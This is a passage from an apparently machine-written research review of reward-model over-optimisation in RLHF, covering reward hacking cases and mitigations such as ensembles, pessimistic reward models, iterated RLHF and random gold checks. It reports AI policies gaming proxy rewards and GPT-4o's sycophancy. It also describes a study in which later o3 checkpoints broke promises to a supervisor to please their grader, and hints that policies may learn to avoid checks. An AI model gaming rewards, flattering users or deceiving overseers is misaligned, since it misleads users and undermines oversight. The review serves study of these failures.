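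Checking the results with another judge can show whether they depend on the gold model. Raychev and colleagues asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with direct-answer and reasoning judges. It preferred the direct-answer story in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. In one setting, 94% of the direct-answer stories opened with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect such repetition.

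Agreement between judges doesn't prove that responses are good. Liu and colleagues found that the policies with very high gold reward had learned a kind of response that the gold judge badly overrated. GPT-4.1, which was not part of the experiment, also gave the same responses high marks on a public benchmark. Training looked successful from the scores, and the problem became clear only when the researchers read the responses.

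## Evidence from human judges, checkable tasks and released models

A gold model can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by checking which outputs people prefer, whether the policy's answers are correct, or what a robot physically does. These checks give fewer and noisier measurements than a gold model. They confirm that heavy optimisation can lower true quality, but they also show failures that don't follow the simulated curve.

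### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They used PPO and a reward model that learned from 60,000 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the best of four summaries. Labellers then preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

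The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The labellers generally liked copying. A simple rule that took the first three sentences of the text beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% of the time for news, and it also beat the trained policy.

One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the policy's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had only supervised training. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers looked mainly for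 copied text because it is a quick way to check accuracy. They inferred this from the results and did not observe the labellers. Labellers and researchers picked the same summary only around 40% of the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

Here the reward model predicted its labellers' choices well, but those choices were a poor guide to what the researchers wanted. Gold-model experiments leave out this gap. More judging by the same labellers wouldn't have exposed it either, because they would have kept preferring the copied text.

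### Human preference at different strengths of optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers, who agreed with the researchers on 77% of paired comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This made human preference a more credible measure of quality, and they used it to test how far they could optimise a reward model.

They trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. One of the policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model,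 far beyond Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats.

This is direct evidence from human judges of the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues later measured with a gold model. Each policy came from a separate run with its own penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how quality changes within a single run. The judges came from the same pool as the people who supplied the training data, so the decline reflects the reward model's failure to predict their preferences, not a fault in their judgement.

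Moderate optimisation worked well. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Some of the improvement came from the length of the summaries. Controlling for length lowered the RLHF policies' preference rate by about 5 points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter policy at about 65%.

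Stiennon and colleagues also compared their learned reward with ROUGE, a hand-written measure that counts the word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. Under best-of-n sampling, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries but only about 50% on the RLHF policy's, which is no better than guessing. The learned reward was therefore the better proxy, although it also failed when optimised strongly enough.

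### Two reward models from one set of comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried a cheaper check than human judgement while building a chat assistant at Anthropic. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies with PPO against one reward model and scored the results with the other.

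The two reward models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other one, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually got low scores from the largest one.

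A growing gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a decline, because both scores can still be rising. Both reward models also learned from the same crowdworkers, so they may share errors, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. This is a stricter test, because the reward models' scores predict how often people should prefer the later snapshot. The crowdworkers found that the policies improved substantially, but not by the amount the reward models predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses during training.

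Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion. Their final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly predicted 74% of choices between responses from early models. Its accuracy fell to 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n and to 67% on responses from RLHF policies. As responses improve, choices between them become harder to predict, so the reward model is least accurate on the output that matters most late in training.

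Their early policies showed what looks like over-optimisation of a learned reward. They gave the same exaggerated reply to almost any sensitive message, such as advising any user who expressed mild displeasure to seek therapy. The policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well within the range.

Bai and colleagues inferred that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and attributed this to how they collected the data. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* of two replies, so that the conversation would continue from there. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, so a bland refusal was enough for a high score. This fits the theory of coverage, but they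 didn't isolate the cause by training a matching policy on differently collected data.

### Mathematical reasoning: high scores and wrong answers

Tasks with a correct answer allow outputs to be judged without relying on anyone's taste. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that checking the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with an invented justification. Such a check is still enough to expose a proxy that gives high scores to wrong answers.

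*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied two process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers trained these proxies to judge steps, not to predict preferences. Skywork's model estimates at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, and Qwen's looks for the first wrong step.

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME. With the Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This answer earned a high reward because each solution was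 scored by its worst step, and the sentence contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

To find out what the Skywork reward model was rewarding, they had the trained policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. On problems from the following year's competition, the average score was 0.25 for the original policy, 0.64 for the trained policy and 0.47 for the rephrased solutions. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the policy got better at mathematics, since its accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

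The design made failure likely because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so its samples contained very few correct solutions to reinforce. Almost the only way training could raise the score was by exploiting the reward model's errors. With a stronger policy or easier problems, training might have produced a real improvement before it exploited those errors.

A reward model's resistance to one kind of attack didn't predict its resistance to exploitation during training. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens worked on new problems. The search failed completely against the Qwen model, yet GRPO exploited that model sooner than the Skywork model.

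### Legal questions: a hand-written proxy

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used as their proxy a formula that rewarded legal citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. They used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, then tested the model on 320 others.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
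| Correct, counting a missing answer as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |

The fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from missing answers. The model had to finish within 256 tokens and put its answer on the last line. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in the limit, so responses grew until they ran out of space before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk also consider that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and note that testing the trained model with a larger limit would separate the two explanations.

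There is no good evidence that the model became better or worse at law. The 65.7% comes from about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% comes from only five answers.

The size of the decline also depends on how one scores missing answers. If a correct answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the average falls only from 0.10 to about 0.04, because the model was initially barely better than chance. The experiment shows that a policy gradient readily optimises a bad formula. It is weak evidence about learned rewards, which usually give at least some weight to whether a response answers the question.

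### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a more realistic failure, in which true reward and a harmful side effect rose together. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The main proxy was Robometer, a reward model that takes camera images as input. It is the closest of these proxies to a preference reward model because its developers trained it with comparisons of robot trajectories, but the experiment used its estimate of the probability of success as the reward. A second proxy, RoboReward-8B, rates a recording from 1 to 5 according to a rubric.

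Luo and colleagues trained the policy with PPO in simulation. As a control, they repeated the training using the simulator's record of how far the correct drawer had opened as the reward. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
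| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The margins of error are between 3 and 5 points. The control shows that practice at opening drawers doesn't by itself make the robot open the wrong one, so the learned rewards caused the increase. Policies trained in simulation behaved similarly on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with true completion.

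Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If true reward is the success rate, it went up. If opening a wrong drawer is as bad as a success is good, true reward fell by 0.7 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would miss the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

The usual test of the reward model would not detect it either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures the robot achieved little, and such failures are easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

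The covariance formula for π* implies that weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if it scores above the starting policy's average. That average was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, so training replaced idle failures with both kinds of outcome. Unlike response D in the four-response example, wrong-drawer failures became more common without outscoring successes.

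Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training, which is rare in this literature. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while ignoring a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. They predicted that Robometer would increase decoy stacking in one of three arrangements. After training, decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

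In a restricted version of the drawer task, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined its movements. In two GRPO runs with Robometer, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, which often opened the wrong drawer, and success fell in both runs. The same proxy therefore led to over-optimisation in this setup, although it had produced a mixed improvement in another.

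### GPT-4o and sycophancy

Developers of released models seldom publish controlled experiments, but some have explained why a model went wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

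According to that account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. The user trials were a weak check on this reward because they relied on the same kind of approval it was based on.

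The explanation is an inference, which OpenAI called an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked the new reward signal. The case is good evidence that a model can pass offline tests and user trials and still get worse in a way that matters, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause.

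### DeepSeek-R1 and the limited use of preference rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with GRPO. For an earlier version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek based rewards only on rules, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. It avoided neural reward models because a policy might exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra computing power and complicate the process.

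DeepSeek couldn't use rules to judge whether general answers were helpful, so it also trained R1 with learned rewards. In the final stage of training, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people.

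In one DeepSeek training run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek inferred that the policy was exploiting biases in the reward model. This is plausible, but the helpfulness reward was not meant to measure programming ability. Training on general conversation could also have weakened the model's programming, even with a perfect helpfulness reward. Human ratings of helpfulness over the same run would have been a more direct test.

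### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

In most of these cases, the policy could have found a rewarded behaviour by trial and error without representing the reward. A more capable model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

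A model that tries to satisfy its grader is hard to recognise when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task it could complete only with that tool.

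| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

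The method also gave mostly correct results on models that the researchers had trained to please a known party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four evaluations. The method may therefore overstate how much a model favours the grader in some settings, although a constant bias wouldn't explain a trend over training.

The documents described an automated grader of code, not a reward model trained on preferences, so applying the result to RLHF requires an extra assumption. If the result does apply, over-optimisation could happen faster, because a policy that acts on beliefs about its grader could start giving response D as soon as it learned that the grader overrates such answers, without first producing D by chance.

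Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from inside models, which Anthropic reported in 2026. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that a reward learned from preferences caused a particular habit.

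### The missing comparison with weighted cloning

Nearly all of these failures occurred under policy gradient training. Ziegler, Stiennon, Bai and their colleagues used PPO, while Tiwari and colleagues, Sahoo and Shenk, and DeepSeek used GRPO. The pattern reflects which method developers choose and doesn't show that weighted cloning is safer. The reports on released models cover only problems that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often either method causes one.

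Luo and colleagues provide rare evidence on weighted cloning with a learned reward. Before some of their PPO experiments, they trained the starting policy for 600 steps on recorded movements weighted by Robometer's scores. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 trials. PPO then raised them further, from 16.6% to 20.4% in a larger test. Both methods therefore seem able to make this error more common, but they used different data and started from different policies, and the rise from 1 to 7 could be partly chance.

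Released models often combine the methods, which makes it even harder to tell which one caused a problem. Between two stages of GRPO, DeepSeek used a form of weighted cloning, fine-tuning R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples sampled from an earlier checkpoint and filtered for quality. The stages used different data and rewards, so we can't tell from R1's results what would have happened if DeepSeek had swapped the two methods.

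## Trials of ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers with an imperfect reward model can try to limit over-optimisation by making the model's scores more cautious, retraining it as the policy changes, or altering the policy's update rule. These remedies may delay the peak in true reward, so that the policy can be optimised further before its quality falls. They may also raise the peak, which gives a better policy even if the developer already knows when to stop. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies with policy gradient or best-of-n, and hardly ever with weighted cloning.

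### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. They tend to agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests the score may be wrong. Of the three common rules for combining the scores, the *mean* rule averages them, the *minimum* rule takes the lowest, and the *variance-penalised* rule subtracts λ times their variance from the mean.

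Suppose five reward models score A, B and C correctly in the four-response example, but give D scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and −1. With λ = 0.5, the optimal policy at β = 1 is then as follows:

| Rule | Combined score for D | Share of D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 5 | 35% | −0.20 |
| Mean | 3 | 7% | 1.03 |
| Variance-penalised | 0.4 | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.1% | 1.33 |

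Averaging raises the peak in true reward from 0.75 to 1.04 and moves it from β = 2.9 to about 0.9. But D still scores higher than C, so true reward eventually falls towards −3 as β decreases. The other two rules give C the highest score, so true reward approaches 2 instead.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested all three rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, 25% of the labels were wrong, to imitate human disagreement.

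Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy, in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. The minimum and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation in this range, but the mean rule did when labels were noisy. These figures compare gold reward at the end of each run, so part of the gain comes from avoiding the single proxies' decline rather than from reaching a higher peak.

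Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward substantially. Every run had a fixed number of steps, so the penalty may have worked partly by keeping the policy from reaching its peak gold reward within those steps, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest.

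Disagreement among the reward models during PPO helps explain why the mean rule is weaker. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level under the mean rule, but to only 1.2 times under a variance penalty. An ensemble of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

### Errors that every member shares

If all five reward models gave D a score of 5, each of the three rules would also give it 5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often this kind of agreement occurs. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't.

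Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, one ensemble member's scores might all be 10 points higher than another's, which would make the minimum across the ensemble meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that kept the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

On data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Ensembles of models with different pretraining worked better than single models or ensembles with shared pretraining. When the largest of these reward models were used to choose the best of 64 summaries, an even larger reward model rated the varied ensemble's choice above the original policy's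 summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

With PPO, ensembles with varied pretraining had the fewest declines, but they still produced failures that no member scored low. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers.

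Members of a reward-model ensemble can disagree near the training data but make the same mistake far from it, and optimisation moves the policy away from that data. A language-model judge not trained on the comparisons detected more over-optimisation than the large reward model that was trained on them.

Combining reward models from different families doesn't guarantee success either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores, one from a Qwen-based reward model and the other from a Llama-based one. Average response length grew from 224 to 728 tokens. Judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the original ones 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after training on the Qwen-based model alone. Taking the lower score limits the reward for responses that only one model scores too highly, but a policy can still exploit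 responses that both score too highly.

An ensemble of five also needs five scores for every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that use fewer resources, such as one network with several output heads, separate LoRA adapters for each member, and a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several others. They usually do this by starting with one pretrained model, which makes shared errors more likely.

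### Pessimistic reward training

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built caution into a single reward model. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n responses) − (average score of reference responses) + c × (loss on the human comparisons)

where c sets the importance of predicting the human choices. This is a contest in which the policy looks for high scores and the reward model lowers the score of whatever the policy finds. Best-of-n makes the contest practical. For a given set of samples, it already finds the highest score, so the policy needs no training during the contest.

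In the four-response example, if the comparisons don't include D, lowering its score doesn't affect the loss on them. Lowering C's score would raise the loss, because people chose C over A and B. The contest therefore lowers D's score and leaves C's mostly unchanged. It would lower D's score even if D were excellent, so this caution makes the policy miss good responses that the data don't cover.

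Xu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger language model to compare the results with human-written summaries. With best-of-64, the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The advantage was 9.8 points at n = 16 but only 2.6 at n = 128, so it may not last under heavier optimisation. The results with PPO were:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
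|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Pessimistic training prevented the collapse at high divergence, but its best result was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty. Combining it with the penalty was worse than using either alone, probably because the combination was too conservative. For summaries, the method mainly made training safer. It also produced a better policy in a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for penalised PPO and 95.0 for DPO.

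### Retraining on the policy's own responses

The policy's output shows where the reward model has become unreliable. In iterated RLHF, which Bai and colleagues used for their assistant, people compare responses from the latest policy, the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, and policy training resumes. Once D is common, it appears in many comparisons, and the reward model learns to give it a low score.

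Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO gives a prediction of the benefit. Suppose a developer divides a run of distance d = √KL into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model of the same quality. If each round starts afresh on the fitted curve, it gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), where α and β are the coefficients of that curve. The total over k rounds is

d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first term is the gain from a single run, so retraining adds βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.79. Covering the same distance in two, three or four rounds would add 1.24, 1.97 or 2.48. By the formula, the new peak is at k times the distance, with k times the gain. This prediction is optimistic because it assumes that distances from separate rounds add up and that each new reward model is as good for its starting policy as the first was for the original.

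*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of PPO, using the same gold model that Coste and colleagues used. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

Iteration raised gold reward and delayed its decline. In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, while after four rounds it stayed positive at high divergence for every way of combining data. The improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. The shrinking improvements are broadly consistent with a logarithm, but Wolf and colleagues didn't fit the formula to their results, and four rounds are too few to distinguish a logarithm from a plateau.

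Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. This also increases the amount of data, which would help even without fresh responses. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than in the first round, so fresh responses help even without more data.

The most reliable design restarted the policy from the original model each round and kept only the improved reward model. The log k prediction assumes that each round continues from the last policy. Wolf and colleagues also tested that design, and it performed worst. The policy over-optimised early, lost variety and couldn't recover, and its average gold reward didn't exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. This shows that a better reward model can't always repair a policy that has over-optimised. However, each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty,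 so the experiment isn't a fair test of many short rounds.

When the proxy reward models were small, averaging the scores or parameters of models from different rounds worked about as well as using the latest model alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to the result from pooling all the data.

### Reusing old comparisons

New human comparisons are expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reweight the old ones. A reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly must compromise, and ordinary training favours accuracy on the reference policy's responses. More data of the same kind won't change that preference. Their method multiplies the loss for a pair of responses a and b by

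(π(a)/π_ref(a)) × (π(b)/π_ref(b))

so that the training data resemble comparisons between the current policy's responses. If the policy has reached π* at β = 1 in the four-response example, a comparison between C and D has a weight of 62, and one between A and B has a weight of 0.15. The reward model would then concentrate on the comparison that exposes its mistake.

This only works if the old data include D. As in weighted cloning, the weights also make the effective sample size small, and here each weight is the product of two ratios. Ackermann and colleagues proved an error bound that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows but is proportional to the largest weight. Raising the weights to a power below 1 makes them less extreme but introduces some bias.

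The method retrains the reward model after a fixed number of policy updates, because retraining after every update would be too slow. In a two-dimensional demonstration, ordinary PPO soon stopped improving, while the corrected version continued to a higher true reward. The corrected version also reportedly outperformed standard PPO and DPO in summarisation and chat. These results suggest that the method can raise the peak true reward without new labels, as long as the existing comparisons cover the policy's new behaviour.

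### Reward models that read the policy's internal states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, also adapt the reward model without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numerical representations the policy computes for each response. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation and gradually gains influence during training. After each policy update, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer, so it adds little computation.

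The training signal comes from the reward model itself. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It also adds a term that widens the differences between scores.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with a language model as judge, from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO and from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO. The responses became slightly shorter, so length doesn't explain the gain. In the RLOO experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%, and updating only the scoring layer of an ordinary reward model gave 31.0%. The hidden states therefore seem to provide useful information.

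It is less clear that R2M reduces over-optimisation. If the reward model scores D highest, R2M labels D as the preferred response and reinforces the mistake. The reward model's accuracy on separate preference data rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, so R2M did more than reinforce the reward model's mistakes. But earlier experiments found that such accuracy is a poor predictor of resistance to optimisation. Huang, Xia and colleagues found a better final policy, but they didn't track an independent gold reward through training, so their results don't show whether the peak moved or whether quality would fall later.

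### Random checks during training

Another option is to score a small share of training responses with a more reliable judge. Wang and colleagues tested this with RLOO, using the average score of two gold models as the judge. With probability p, they replaced a response's proxy reward with the gold score. When this happened and the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance, they also applied a penalty of F for each point beyond the tolerance.

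They kept pF at 1 to compare frequent small fines with rare large ones. Two other language models then judged how often the trained policy's response was better than the original policy's:

| Type of check | Share checked | Fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Gold score only | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
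| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% |

For the same expected fine, the win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the frequency of checks (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe fines made training erratic. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% check rate and −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined responses could dominate an update.

Most of the benefit came from raising the share of responses checked from 2% to 5%. A full run produced 307,200 responses, so checking 5% took about 15,400 gold scores and achieved nearly half the gain from checking all of them. Raising the share to 20% took another 46,000 checks and added only half a point.

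Targeted checks examined responses whose proxy score was well above their score from a reward model of another family. They gained about as much per check as random checks did. The number of targeted checks also rose during training, because Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to select 5% of the original policy's responses, and the trained policies exceeded it more often. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which might mean that the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the difference from random checks was not statistically clear.

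The gap between proxy and gold reward is a poor measure of success here. Without checks, 41% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Rare, severe penalties reduced this share to 20% but hardly improved the responses. Targeted checks gave the best win rate of the partial checks but didn't raise average gold reward. The experiment doesn't explain why the gold models and judges disagreed.

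Gold reward levelled off in the unchecked runs but barely fell, so the experiment tests whether checks raise the plateau and can't show whether they prevent a severe decline. It also compared the checks with a simpler remedy, a length penalty. The penalty reduced average length to 152 tokens but lowered the win rate to 60.4%, below the result with no remedy.

If people did the checks, they would have to score responses on the same scale as the proxy, and Ziegler and colleagues found such scores inconsistent. A developer could also use the checks with weighted cloning, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this. If the weights for each prompt add up to 1, a heavily penalised response gets a weight near zero, so rare large penalties should be less disruptive than with policy gradient.

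### Changes to the update rule

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy. It avoids the decline in true reward caused by over-optimisation but can't raise the peak. The KL penalty had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

A different divergence can change which responses the policy favours, and therefore how high the peak is. The χ² penalty that Huang, Block and colleagues used for sampling also has a training version, χPO, which modifies DPO. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, χPO had a win rate of 39.2% on summaries, compared with 38.8% for DPO and 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty, and it did worse than DPO on film reviews. The χ² penalty's large advantage in the four-response example has therefore not carried over to these tasks, although Xu and colleagues used their own implementation of χPO.

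*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in DPO's built-in restraint on policy change. Let ρ be log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss is approximately a constant plus a term that decreases as ρ grows and a term proportional to the average of ρ², which penalises moving ρ away from zero.

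If the responses come from the current policy, reducing the ρ² term has the same effect as reducing KL(π‖π_ref). With old responses, this stops being true once the policy changes. The term then also lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which adds to DPO's drift towards responses outside the data.

To correct this, Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair by the same product of probability ratios that Ackermann and colleagues use, and cap the weight to keep training stable. In a small example with four actions, the gradient of the ordinary ρ² term could point away from the KL gradient at low β, while the gradient of the weighted version stayed closely aligned with it. They report less over-optimisation than with other regularised methods, especially when the constraint was loose.

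The correction needs no new samples or labels, but it can't supply information missing from the data. If the policy makes both responses in a pair ten times less likely, the pair's weight falls to 0.01 and training on it nearly stops. This limits further drift, but the policy still can't learn from the pair that D is bad.

### Cost and use with cloning

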